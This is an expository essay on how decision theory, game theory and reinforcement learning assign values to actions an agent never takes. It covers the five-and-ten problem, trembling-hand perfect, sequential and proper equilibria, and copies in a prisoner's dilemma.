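# Small Forced Randomness and the Value of Actions an Agent Never Takes

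## Why does an agent have no value for an action it never takes?

An action counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if an agent took a given action, including one it will not take. Most theories of choice rely on such claims. The agent lists its options, assigns each a value (usually the average payoff it expects) and takes the option with the highest value. It takes only one option, so the other values describe things that do not happen. If the agent knows beforehand which option it will take, it can end up with no values for the rest. This problem has come up in game theory, reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn from rewards by trial and error) and the theory of agents that reason about themselves. The solutions in all three fields look similar, in that they give the neglected action a small chance of being taken, or at least stop the agent from ruling it out.

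The simplest case is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a 5 dollar bill or a 10 dollar bill, and it cares only about money. Obviously it should take the 10. Yet a standard method of reasoning can break down even here, as Demski and Garrabrant explain in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the puzzles that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. The method is to condition on the action, that is, to ask how probable an outcome B is given that the agent takes action A:

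P(B|A) = P(B and A) / P(A)

Suppose the agent is certain that it will take the 5. Then "the agent takes the 10" and "the agent takes the 10 and ends up with 10 dollars" both have probability 0, so the formula gives 0/0.

The value is undefined rather than zero. Multiplying out the formula gives x × 0 = 0, where x is the missing probability, and every x satisfies that equation. The agent's beliefs are therefore just as compatible with "taking the 10 would get me nothing" as with "taking the 10 would get me 10 dollars". If the agent comes to accept the first claim, it takes the 5, so its certainty that it would not take the 10 is correct, and its probabilities contain no inconsistency from which it could detect the error.

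An agent can reach such certainty through self-knowledge. A deterministic program in a deterministic world will take exactly one action, so a sufficiently accurate description of that world gives every other action probability zero, as Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. Standard Bayesian theory requires this certainty, because it assigns probability 1 to all logical truths, including the output of a known program. Demski and Garrabrant are interested in the confusion because it appears even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger of two bills. They do not expect real machines to get that choice wrong.

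### The same gap in games, in learning and in proofs

Game theorists met this problem in moves that players never make. In a small game from van Damme's handbook chapter *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002), player 1 can end the game at once, which gives a payoff of 1 to player 1 and 3 to player 2, or hand the move to player 2. Player 2 then chooses between an outcome that gives 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, and an outcome that gives both of them 0. Suppose player 1 plans to end the game, and player 2 plans to choose 0 for both if given the move. These plans form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing plans alone. Player 1 would get 0 instead of 1 by handing over the move, and player 2 gets 3 regardless of what player 2 plans. Player 2 would do better to choose 1 over 0 if given the move, but planning to choose 0 doesn't reduce player 2's payoff because the probability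 of having to carry out the plan is zero.

Player 2 would at least know what to do if the move did come, but often a player can see that something unexpected has happened without seeing what. In an example from Milchtaich's *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2026), player 1's equilibrium strategy is to stay out, though player 1 could also enter by playing L or R. Player 2 would notice an entry but not which kind, and the better reply may depend on the kind. Both kinds have probability zero, so conditioning on an entry gives 0/0 again. Weak sequential equilibrium, a solution concept in the open textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015), permits any belief at such a point. In a market example from *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026), where sellers know more about quality than buyers do, the buyer's belief that every unused price signals low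 quality gives sellers a reason to leave those prices unused.

In reinforcement learning, an agent has no value for an action it never takes because it has no data on what follows that action. The agent chooses each action using a policy, a rule based on its current situation or its history so far. It can estimate the value of a state-action pair (a situation and an action available in it) by averaging the rewards that followed when it took that action there. If the policy has never chosen that action in that situation, the average is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Programmers usually avoid this error by supplying a starting number, but that number doesn't come from the agent's experience.

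Suppose a learner faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly without knowing what the bills are worth. Both estimates start at 0, it happens to take the 5 first, and from then on it takes whichever bill has the higher estimate. After a thousand rounds, its estimate for the 5 is 5 and its estimate for the 10 is still 0. Any question about the 10 is off-policy for this learner, meaning that it concerns an action the learner's current way of acting never produces. An analyst couldn't answer the question from the learner's records either, because they lack overlap, the condition that whoever collected the data took every action under evaluation with positive probability.

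An agent that reasons about itself can reach the same position without any data. *Spurious Counterfactuals*, a short Alignment Forum entry, describes an agent that knows it will go left. In classical logic a false statement implies anything, so "if I go right, I get -10" is true for this agent, and so is "if I go right, I get +10". Logic therefore gives the agent every value for going right, which is no more useful than having no value, as in probability theory. An agent that acts on the -10 goes left, which makes the statement about -10 true. Through Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, an agent can get caught in this loop even when going right is better.

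### Undefined, uncorrected and mismatched values

Three separate defects are at work in these cases, and a remedy for one may leave the others untouched.

The value of an action with probability zero is undefined because calculating it means dividing zero by zero. Any positive probability, however small, avoids this, and several theories assume one. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) considers only reasoners with "imperfect knowledge", who give every possible decision a strictly positive probability. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, impose a similar condition on an agent's model of its own actions, since otherwise the agent could not deliberate about some of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* requires players to give positive prior probability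 to any information they may receive, also to avoid dividing by zero. These assumptions guarantee that a value exists, but not that it is accurate.

An uncorrected value is a wrong estimate that persists because the agent avoids the action and so never produces the evidence against it. The learner's estimate of 0 for the 10 dollar bill is an example. An estimate that is too high doesn't persist in this way, because it leads the agent to try the action. If the learner had started with an estimate of 20 for the 10 dollar bill, it would have taken the bill, received 10, revised the estimate and kept taking the bill. Demski and Garrabrant call a prediction a spurious counterfactual when it wrongly marks an action as bad and so stops the agent from taking it.

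Whole groups of players can settle into this state. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) studies equilibria in which every player correctly predicts what the others do along the path that play actually follows, but may be wrong about how they would respond to a departure from it. Players who learn only from observed play never see evidence of the mistake. In van Damme's game, a player 1 who expects player 2 to choose the outcome that gives both players 0 will end the game every time and collect 1 when 3 was available, no matter how many rounds they play. But if player 1 knows player 2's payoffs, player 1 can work out that player 2 prefers 1 to 0 and hand over the move. The paper builds a stricter equilibrium concept on this kind of deduction. The deduction requires knowing what the other player wants, and a learner in an unfamiliar environment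 has nothing comparable to reason from.

A mismatched value is harder to spot, because it is the correct value for a different event from the one the agent has to choose. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose, with invented figures, that the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10, that a ray strikes one time in a million, and that the damage subtracts 100. Going right has positive probability, so its conditional value is defined, and it equals 10 - 100 = -90. Records from a billion such agents would show the same value, because every agent that went right was damaged. But an undamaged agent that decided to go right would get 10. Soares and Fallenstein use a similar case to argue that the undefined distribution is only part of the difficulty, because even when the agent has some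 uncertainty about its action, the distribution may still contain spurious correlations with whatever could make the agent act that way.

### Conditioning on an action and choosing it

What separates the -90 from the 10 is the difference between a conditional and a counterfactual. A conditional value describes the cases in which the action occurs, whatever else is true of those cases. A counterfactual value describes what would happen if this agent, in its actual situation, took the action. Decision theorists disagree about how to calculate the number that should guide a choice, and the two main proposals differ in one term. Everitt and colleagues write them with a hidden state s, some fact about the world that the agent cannot observe, an action a and an outcome e:

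Evidential: P(e|a) = Σ P(e|s,a) P(s|a)

Causal: P(e|do(a)) = Σ P(e|s,a) P(s)

The sums run over all hidden states. In evidential evaluation, the agent values an action by what is likely given that it takes the action, so the action counts as evidence about s. In causal evaluation, the agent values an action by what taking it causes, without changing its beliefs about s.

Their example is a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Someone hands the agent a kitten. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that petting it is worth 1, having the parasite is worth -10, half the population has the parasite, and 80% of hosts pet kittens, compared with 20% of everyone else. Among those who pet, 80% have the parasite, so the evidential value of petting is 1 - 8 = -7. Among those who refrain, 20% have it, so the value of refraining is -2, and under evidential evaluation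 the agent should not pet the kitten. Under causal evaluation, the chance of infection is 50% either way, because petting the kitten cannot infect the agent. Petting is then worth 1 - 5 = -4 and refraining is worth -5, so the agent should pet the kitten.

In the cosmic-ray case, causal evaluation can turn the mismatched value back into an undefined one. It puts the chance of damage back at one in a million, which would make going right worth almost exactly 10. But the formula also depends on P(e|s,a) for an undamaged agent that goes right, and no undamaged agent ever does. The value is therefore undefined unless someone supplies that probability from knowledge of how the path works. This is why Everitt and colleagues require every action to have positive probability in every hidden state, not just on average across those states.

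Causal evaluation is not always the obvious choice either. Soares and Fallenstein reject both methods. To argue against the evidential one, they imagine an agent that sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly, and who knows whether there is a scandal, demands 100 million dollars. The researcher sends the demand only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the agent receives the demand, paying implies that there is no scandal and that it loses only the 100 million, while refusing implies that there is a scandal and that it loses 150 million. An evidential agent therefore pays, although paying has no effect on whether a scandal occurred. Because it would pay, it receives the demand in the 99.6% of cases where there is no scandal.

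The case against the causal method uses a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal agent treats the other's chance of cooperating as a fixed p, values cooperation at 2p and defection at 2p + 1, and defects. Its copy does the same, so both get 1. Many decision theorists accept that result as rational. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) does not. Its agents predict their own actions along with everything else, reason evidentially, and can justify cooperating with a copy. The disagreement matters for mismatched values because whether a number belongs to the wrong event depends partly on which method one accepts. The correlation looks like a distraction in the kitten and cosmic-ray cases, but it may be what the agent most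 needs to take into account when the environment contains a predictor, meaning a part that forecasts the agent's behaviour and acts on the forecast.

### Three repairs, one of them random

Game theorists suppose that each player has a small probability of making an unintended move, called a tremble, and then usually let that probability shrink to zero. In reinforcement learning, an agent using epsilon-exploration actually does take each available action at random with a small probability, epsilon. In the theory of self-reasoning agents, an agent following the chicken rule immediately takes any action it proves it will not take.

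Only epsilon-exploration makes an agent act at random. Trembles are part of the theorist's calculation. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* uses them to account for what the buyer would think of an unused price, without any seller having to quote one by mistake. The chicken rule is a deterministic exploration step, a clause in the agent's program that makes it take an action for a reason other than the action's estimated value. If the agent proves that it will avoid an action, it takes that action. This would make the proof false, so the rule never fires as long as the agent's proofs are sound.

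## How do trembling hands give unreached moves a value?

Suppose a market has one firm, the incumbent, and a second firm, the entrant, is deciding whether to enter. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can fight, which gives each firm -1, or accommodate, which gives each firm 1.

"Stay out, and fight if the entrant comes in" is a Nash equilibrium. The entrant expects a fight, which would give it -1, so it stays out and gets 0. The incumbent then gets 2 even if it plans to fight. As in van Damme's game, the bad plan can be part of an equilibrium because play never reaches the point where it would be carried out.

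Now suppose that the entrant means to stay out but comes in by mistake with probability ε. The incumbent's two plans are then worth:

Fight: 2(1 - ε) - ε = 2 - 3ε

Accommodate: 2(1 - ε) + ε = 2 - ε

Accommodating is better by 2ε. If ε is 0.01, it gives the incumbent an expected payoff of 1.99 instead of 1.97. If ε is one in a million, the gap is only two millionths, but an incumbent that maximises its payoff still has a reason to accommodate. The entrant can work this out, so it expects 1 from entering and enters, which means the old equilibrium no longer holds.

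The size of ε doesn't change which action is better, because ε multiplies the whole comparison. After an entry, accommodating is worth 2 more to the incumbent than fighting. Before the entrant moves, the incumbent multiplies that gap by the chance of entry and gets 2ε, which is positive whenever ε is and zero only when ε is zero. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, interprets a similar entry game this way, with the entrant entering through a lapse of judgement. The incumbent in that game gets 50 from colluding and 0 from fighting, so the gap before entry is 50ε.

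### Perturbed games and their limits

The economist Reinhard Selten had already found a way to reject the incumbent's threat without assuming that players make mistakes. In 1965 he proposed that an equilibrium of the whole game should also be an equilibrium of every subgame. A subgame starts at a single point where the player to move knows exactly what has happened, and it contains everything that can follow. The incumbent's decision after entry is a subgame, and fighting is not an equilibrium of that subgame.

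Ten years later, in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) judged this test too weak for games in which players lack information about earlier moves. He had called equilibria that pass it "perfect". In the abstract, he concedes that this use of the word was "premature", renames them "subgame perfect" and gives the old name to a stricter concept.

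The stricter concept uses perturbed games, which add to the original game the rule that wherever a player moves, they must give each available action at least some minimum probability above zero. The minimum can differ from action to action, and the minimums at any one point must add up to less than 1. In an equilibrium of the perturbed game, an action that is not a best reply gets only its minimum probability.

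The theorist then takes a sequence of perturbed games in which all the minimums shrink towards zero, and picks an equilibrium of each. If those equilibria converge to a combination of strategies, that combination is a perfect equilibrium of the original game. The minimums are zero in the limit, so a perfect equilibrium can still give some actions probability zero.

In the entry game, suppose each move has a minimum probability of ε. The incumbent fights with probability ε, so the entrant's expected payoff from entering is (1 - ε) - ε = 1 - 2ε. This is positive when ε is below one half, so the entrant stays out only with the minimum probability. As ε shrinks, play converges to "enter, accommodate", the only perfect equilibrium.

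Selten proved that every finite game with perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did, has at least one perfect equilibrium. Each perturbed game has an equilibrium for the same reason that ordinary finite games do. Each of these equilibria is a finite list of probabilities between 0 and 1, so an infinite sequence of them, taken as the trembles shrink to zero, has a subsequence that converges. The limit of that subsequence is a perfect equilibrium.

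### Selten's horse

Selten's horse is a three-player game that Selten gave as an example of where subgame perfection fails. Player 1 plays either R, which passes the move to player 2, or L, which passes it to player 3. Player 2 plays either R, which ends the game, or L, which passes the move to player 3. Player 3 then chooses R or L without knowing which of the others played L.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Payoffs to players 1, 2, 3 |
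|---|---|---|---|
| R | R | does not move | 1, 1, 1 |
| R | L | R | 4, 4, 0 |
| R | L | L | 0, 0, 1 |
| L | does not move | R | 3, 2, 2 |
| L | does not move | L | 0, 0, 0 |

In one Nash equilibrium, player 1 plays L, player 3 plays R, and player 2 plans to play R if given the move. Player 1 gets 3 and would get 1 by switching. Player 3 gets 2 and would get 0 by switching. Player 2 gets 2 and has no influence on the result. But if player 2 did get to move and still expected R from player 3, player 2 would get 4 from L and only 1 from R, so the plan is not credible, like the incumbent's threat. The equilibrium still depends on that plan, because if player 2 planned to play R with a probability below 1/3, player 1 would expect more than 3 from R and would no longer play L.

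Subgame perfection does not rule out this equilibrium. Player 2's decision does not begin a subgame, because player 3 moves next and cannot tell the position after player 2's move from the one after player 1 plays L. The only subgame is the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect.

A perturbed game does reveal the flaw in the plan. Suppose every move must have a probability of at least 0.01, and players 1 and 3 stay as close to the equilibrium as they can. Player 2 now gets to move at least one time in a hundred, and when that happens, L yields an expected 4 × 0.99 = 3.96, while R yields 1. Player 2 therefore plays L as often as the rules allow. Player 1 then expects about 3.93 from R and 2.97 from L, and so switches to R. The perturbed game has no equilibrium near the one under test, and making the minimums smaller does not bring one closer.

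In the perfect equilibria listed in *Taming selten's horse with impulse response* (Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten, 2025), players 1 and 2 both play R, and player 3 plans to play R with a probability of at most 1/4. Player 3 never moves here, and the value of player 3's options depends on whether player 1 or player 2 would have played L to give player 3 the move. Let μ be the probability that it was player 1. Then R is worth 2μ to player 3 and L is worth 1 - μ, so L is better when μ is below 1/3.

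With every minimum at ε, the perturbed game has an equilibrium in which player 1 plays L with probability ε and player 2 plays L with probability 2ε/(1 - ε), slightly more than required. This makes μ exactly 1/3, so player 3 is indifferent and can play R with probability 1/4. Player 2 is then also indifferent, since L gives 4 × 1/4 = 1, the same as R. Player 1 gets 1 from R and 3/4 from L, and so plays L no more than the minimum. As ε shrinks, players 1 and 2 end up playing R with certainty and everyone gets 1. Selten's test checks whether the plans would hold up after a slip, not how well the players fare, so it rejects the equilibrium with payoffs of 3, 2 and 2 even though every player does better there.

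### Sequential equilibrium

David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed a related concept in 1982, the sequential equilibrium, which attaches explicit beliefs to the points that play never reaches. It consists of a strategy for each player and a belief for each decision point, which assigns a probability to every position the player might be in. Given those beliefs, each player's strategy must be optimal from every point onwards, including points that the strategies rule out.

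The beliefs must also be consistent. Where weak sequential equilibrium permits any belief, Kreps and Wilson required a belief to be the limit of ordinary conditional probabilities, computed from strategies that give every action a positive chance and converge to the equilibrium. If h is one position, I is the set of positions the player cannot tell apart, and P_n is the probability under the nth set of strategies, then:

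μ(h) = lim P_n(h) / P_n(I)

Both probabilities may shrink to zero, but every P_n(I) is positive, so the calculation is never 0/0. In the horse, if player 1 slips with probability 1/n² and player 2 with probability 1/n, a slip by player 1 becomes negligible compared with a slip by player 2 as n grows. Player 3's μ then goes to 0, and L is the right choice. If both slip with probability 1/n, μ goes to 1/2 and R is better, so the belief can depend on which mistakes the theorist assumes.

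Game theorists have disagreed about whether consistency is a natural requirement. *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (Hillas and Kohlberg, 1996) reports that Kreps and Wilson offered a more basic justification for it, but Kreps and Garey Ramey later showed that this justification was fatally flawed. Kohlberg and Philip Reny then derived consistency from a different assumption, roughly that watching one play of the game would not change anyone's view of how an identical game will go.

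A perfect equilibrium strategy must be a best reply while the trembles are still present, whereas a sequential equilibrium strategy has to be optimal only in the limit. In Rasmusen's Tremble Game, Smith can stay out or go in, and if Smith goes in, Jones chooses Up or Down. With payoffs invented to fit the game, staying out gives each player 1, going in followed by Up gives Smith 1 and Jones 2, and going in followed by Down gives both 0. "In, Up" is subgame perfect and sequential, since Jones prefers Up and Smith loses nothing by going in. But if Jones plays Down by mistake with probability δ, going in is worth only 1 - δ to Smith, who therefore stays out, so "In, Up" is not perfect. The tremble breaks Smith's tie by making going in risky; it doesn't fill in a missing value, because Jones's move was already reached in this equilibrium.

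Raising Smith's payoff from "In, Up" slightly, from 1 to 1/(1 - δ), restores the equilibrium because going in is again worth exactly 1. This illustrates a general result of Kreps and Wilson that Dilmé (2025) takes as a starting point in *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies*. A game's sequential equilibria are exactly the limits of Nash equilibria of versions with small mistakes and slightly altered payoffs, as both changes shrink to zero. Perfect equilibrium allows the mistakes but holds the payoffs fixed, so every perfect equilibrium is sequential. The reverse also holds except for a thin set of payoffs, such as those with Smith's tie.

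In practice, theorists find it much easier to check that an equilibrium is sequential than that it is perfect. Miltersen (2008) gives a formal basis for part of this difference in *Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard*. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubted at the time, no algorithm can always determine in polynomial time whether a given equilibrium without randomisation is perfect when three players move simultaneously.

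### Whose hand trembles, and how often?

Selten's minimum probabilities apply to single moves, so a slip at one move doesn't change the chance of a slip at the next. Selten modeled this by treating each decision point as a separate agent with the player's payoffs, in what is called the agent normal form. A theorist can instead apply the tremble to a whole strategy, so that a player who errs picks the wrong plan for the entire game.

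Dilmé shows the difference in a game where player 1 moves twice. Player 1 can stop immediately, for a payoff of 2 each, or continue. Player 2 can then stop, for 1 each, or continue. Player 1 finally chooses between 3 each and 0 each. It seems obvious that both should continue and collect 3, and they do when trembles affect single moves. Even if player 1 continues by mistake, player 2 still expects player 1 to choose 3 each at the end, so continuing is worth nearly 3 to both players. Player 1 would get only 2 by stopping, and therefore continues on purpose.

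With trembles on whole strategies, stopping at once can remain an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 mistakenly follows the plan "continue, then choose 0" with probability 1/n and "continue, then choose 3" with probability 1/n². If player 1 is supposed to stop but continues, a final choice of 0 is n times as likely as 3. With n = 10, player 2 expects 3/11 from continuing and 1 from stopping, and so stops. Player 1 foresees this and stops at once, taking 2. Dilmé interprets the tremble here as a small chance that player 1 is irrational throughout.

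This resembles the case of the agent with circuits damaged by a cosmic ray. The first move to continue has positive probability and a well-defined value, but it is the move's value when player 1 is probably irrational. Whether player 2 should use that value depends on how player 2 should interpret the unexpected move. Trembles on single moves imply that it was an isolated slip, while trembles on whole strategies also allow it to be evidence that player 1 is irrational.

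Equilibrium concepts also differ in whether players allow for their own future slips. In a perfect equilibrium, players allow for their own slips as well as those of others. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, which van Damme introduced in 1984, each player allows for the slips of others but expects to carry out their own plan. *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier, 2019) gives a small game in which this matters. Player 1 either keeps a decision or hands it to player 2, and whoever has it chooses between 1 for both players and 0 for both. Suppose player 1 slips 2% of the time and player 2 slips 1% of the time. If player 1 allows for both players' slips, they expect 0.98 from keeping the decision and 0.99 from handing it over, so handing it over is part of a perfect equilibrium. If player 1 ignores their own slips, they expect 1 from keeping the decision, so they keep it.

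Handing over the decision looks like a poor strategy, since keeping it and choosing 1 does at least as well whatever player 2 does, and better if player 2 errs. But quasi-perfection also allows an odd choice. Suppose a single player can take 1 now or go on to a second choice between 1 and 0. Going on is quasi-perfect, even though the player risks a slip for no gain. Selten's concept rules it out. Blume and Meier compromise by letting players allow for their own slips but treat them as infinitely less likely than everyone else's.

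The two concepts can even share no equilibrium. Hillas and Kohlberg describe a voting game by Jean-François Mertens in which two players agree on the right decision and vote on who should make it. If both name the same player, that player decides. If each names the other, the right decision follows automatically. If each names themselves, a coin toss picks who decides. The right decision gives both players 10, while a wrong one gives 0 to the player who made it and 1 to the other.

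At least one player must be as error-prone as the other or more so, and that player does better by voting for the opponent. If the opponent votes for themselves, the decision goes to someone at least as reliable, without a coin toss. If the opponent votes for the player, the right decision is automatic. In every perfect equilibrium, then, at least one player certainly votes for the other. A player who expects to make no mistakes instead votes for themselves, to avoid the opponent's mistakes. Mertens preferred quasi-perfection. For almost all payoffs, the choice between perfection and quasi-perfection makes no difference, because perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibria then coincide. The disagreement over whole strategies is more robust, because Dilmé's game has no ties that a small change in payoffs could break.

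### Mistakes that nobody has to make

According to Hillas and Kohlberg, Selten's original idea was that players may come close to perfect rationality but never reach it, so there is always some chance of a mistake. The theory then treats perfect rationality as the limit of slightly imperfect rationality, and a rational player's plan has to make sense just short of that limit. Hillas and Kohlberg also offer a reading without mistakes, in which the small probabilities express a player's doubt about what the others will do. They connect this reading with quasi-perfection, because players have no such doubt about their own plans.

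Dilmé removes irrationality altogether by assuming that all players are rational but that each player's true payoffs differ slightly from those in the game's description. The other players cannot observe these true payoffs. A few of the possible payoffs make even a normally foolish strategy the best one, so every move has some chance of occurring. As the uncertainty shrinks, the surviving equilibria are exactly those that Dilmé obtains by combining trembles on whole strategies with small changes in payoffs.

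On any of these readings, nobody actually has to tremble, so the players lose nothing, but they also get no data. The payoffs of -1 and 1 after an entry come from the description of the game, and the tremble only gives the incumbent a reason to take them into account. If that description were wrong and the incumbent really got 1.5 from fighting, the calculation would still favour accommodating by 2ε, and imagining more entries would not correct it. A learner who does not know the payoffs has to try the action to learn them.

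Real players generate data about such moves, and in the horse game the data do not favour the perfect equilibrium. Neugebauer and colleagues had 378 people play it for money at the University of Magdeburg. In each period, the participants set how often to play R, and a computer played the game 100 times at those frequencies. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups every period for 50 periods, 37% of plays ended with the 3, 2, 2 outcome of the rejected equilibrium and 17% with the 1, 1, 1 outcome of the perfect one. In groups that stayed together for a longer session, the figures were 73% and 10%.

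People who will meet again have reasons to keep a good arrangement going, so the fixed groups are not a clean test of a game played once. The reshuffled groups are a closer test, and the perfect equilibrium fit their play poorly too. Selten's argument about player 2 fit the results better than the equilibrium it supports. Player 2 most often chose to play L with certainty (about 38% of the time), which is the best reply if player 2 gets to move and expects player 3 to play R.

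## Does the answer depend on which mistakes are assumed?

In the entry game, only one mistake mattered, and its probability made no difference. In Selten's horse, two different mistakes could give player 3 the move, and the right reply depended on how likely each was relative to the other. In general, if mistakes with probabilities a and b can lead to the same surprise, the chance that the first one caused it is a/(a + b). If a stays a fixed multiple of b as both shrink to zero, this fraction stays constant, and different multiples can give it any value between 0 and 1. Making the mistakes rarer therefore doesn't determine the limit, so the theorist has to assume something about how likely the mistakes are relative to each other.

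### Myerson's game

A small game shows how much can depend on this assumption. Player 1 chooses T or M, and player 2 simultaneously chooses L or C. Both get 1 if they choose T and L, and 0 otherwise. (M, C) is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can get more than 0 by switching alone. But it is not perfect, because if player 2 plays L by mistake with any positive probability, T is worth that probability to player 1, while M is worth 0.

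The economist Roger Myerson extended this game by giving each player a third, worse option. Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, lists the payoffs, which are the same for both players:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 0 | -9 |
| M | 0 | 0 | -7 |
| B | -9 | -7 | -7 |

Player 1 has no reason to choose B, because M does at least as well against everything and better against L and C. Player 2 has no reason to choose R, for the same reason. Yet the new options rescue "M, C". Suppose player 2 means to play C but plays L by mistake with probability a and R by mistake with probability b. Player 1's options are then worth:

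T: a - 9b

M: -7b

M is at least as good as T when R is at least half as likely as L (a ≤ 2b). If each mistake happens one time in a thousand, T is worth -0.008 and M is worth -0.007, so player 1 stays with M. Player 2 stays with C by the same calculation. If R is only a quarter as likely as L, T is better and the equilibrium no longer holds.

"M, C" counts as perfect because perfection requires only one sequence of shrinking trembles that supports the equilibrium, and equal trembles provide one. Every option added to a game adds possible mistakes, and so more sequences to choose from. Dán gives a shortcut for two-player games, where an equilibrium is perfect exactly when neither player's strategy is weakly dominated. A strategy is weakly dominated if another does at least as well in every case and better in some. T weakly dominates M in the small game, but not in the larger one, because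 of the -9 in the corner.

The incumbent's empty threat can return in the same way. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that the entrant can also enter so clumsily that it loses 4 whatever the incumbent does. The incumbent can't tell the two kinds of entry apart, and after a clumsy entry it gets 1 from fighting and 0 from accommodating. Compared with accommodating, fighting gains it 1 after a clumsy entry and loses it 2 after an ordinary one. If clumsy entries are more than twice as likely as ordinary ones, the incumbent should plan to fight, and the entrant should stay out. The entrant would never enter clumsily on purpose, since every other option is better for it.

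Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, responded by restricting the mistakes. In a proper equilibrium, players make more harmful mistakes much less often than less harmful ones. If one action is worse for a player than another, its probability can be at most ε times the other's, and ε then shrinks to zero. When player 1 plays M, playing R lowers player 2's payoff by about 7 and playing L lowers it by almost nothing, so b can be at most εa. M's advantage over T is 2b - a, which is at most (2ε - 1)a. This is negative once ε is below 1/2, so player 1 abandons M, and "M, C" is not proper.

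Myerson showed that proper equilibria always exist and are always perfect, but that a perfect equilibrium may not be proper. In the larger game, the Nash equilibria without randomisation are "T, L", "M, C" and "B, R". The first two are perfect, but only "T, L" is proper.

That intuitive answer assumes that mistakes become rarer when more is at stake. People may well take more care then, but a faulty circuit doesn't, and neither does a program that explores by picking among its actions with equal probability. Against a player 2 that errs like that, a equals b and M is the better reply. Properness is also a stronger assumption than necessary in this game, since "M, C" already fails if R is slightly less than half as likely as L.

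Blume and Meier also fix a ratio when they treat a player's own future slips as infinitely rarer than other people's. They suggest extending this to groups with a shared identity, whose members might trust one another's play more than an outsider's. Each of these ratios may suit some players, but the payoffs alone don't imply any of them.

### Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

In Myerson's game, one player makes all the relevant mistakes. If two players are copies of the same program, their mistakes may also be linked.

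Suppose two copies play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both are certain to cooperate, and each wants to know whether that is its best choice. Defecting has probability zero, so its value has to come from a limit. Let q be the limiting probability that the other copy defects, given that this one does. Then:

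Cooperate: 3

Defect: 1 × q + 5 × (1 - q) = 5 - 4q

Cooperating is better exactly when 3 > 5 - 4q, which means q > 1/2. The value of cooperating is known, because the probability that the other copy cooperates, given that this one does, approaches 1 as joint cooperation becomes certain.

The value of q depends on what causes the defections. Let x be the probability that both copies defect and y the probability that only this one does, so q is the limit of x/(x + y). If each copy slips independently with probability ε, then x = ε² and y = ε(1 - ε). The fraction equals ε, which goes to 0, so q is 0 and defecting is worth 5. If every slip comes from a fault that both copies share, y is 0 and q is 1, so defecting is worth 1.

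Both kinds of slip may occur. Suppose that in a million rounds this copy defects 100 times, and the other copy joins it in 60 of them. Then q is 0.6, defecting is worth 2.6, and cooperating is right. If the other copy joins it in only 40, defecting is worth 3.4. These values would be the same if all the slips were a thousand times rarer.

The threshold of 1/2 comes from the payoffs. In general, the threshold is the extra payoff from defecting alone instead of cooperating together, divided by the extra payoff from defecting alone instead of defecting together, which here is 2/4. In some versions of the dilemma, joint cooperation pays 1,000,000 dollars, joint defection pays 1,000 and defecting alone pays 1,001,000. The threshold is then 1/1000, so even a weak link between the copies' mistakes favours cooperation.

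If both copies are certain to defect instead, the value of cooperating is missing. Let r be the limiting probability that the other copy cooperates, given that this one does. Cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth 1, so defection is the best choice as long as r is below 1/3. Joint defection can therefore persist when the copies' slips are independent (r = 0), but not when they are fully shared (r = 1).

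Selten's perturbed games allow only independent slips, so q is 0 by assumption. This matches causal evaluation, in which one copy's choice has no bearing on the other's. Linked slips match evidential evaluation. A theorist can't settle the dispute between the two by adding slips, because choosing independent or linked slips already favors one of them.

The choice of method can matter even when the link is imperfect. Soares and Fallenstein think it is prudent to cooperate with an opponent guaranteed to match one's action 90% of the time. With the payoffs used here, cooperating would then be worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4.

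### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues run into the same limit in a theory of learning. Their embedded Bayesian agents consider hypotheses about whole universes, including the agent's own behaviour, so they learn from their own actions as well as from what they observe. An agent that cooperates, for example, may become more confident that it lives in a universe where agents like it cooperate. Because these agents reason evidentially, they need a conditional probability for every action.

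The theory therefore requires a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent's model must give positive probability to every possible history and to every action that could come next. This is easy to arrange at the start by including a single hypothesis under which everything happens at random.

If an agent's hypotheses include the true universe, the agent's predictions converge to the truth as it learns, including its predictions of its own actions. An agent that always cooperates in some situation therefore becomes increasingly certain that it will cooperate there, and the probability it assigns to defecting approaches zero.

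Meulemans and colleagues define the missing conditional probabilities through a conditional completion. They take a sequence of models that each have a grain of uncertainty and that converge to the limiting model, then use the limits of the conditional probabilities in that sequence. Kreps and Wilson obtained beliefs for sequential equilibrium in much the same way, but from sequences in which the players' slips are independent. A conditional completion allows the slips to depend on one another.

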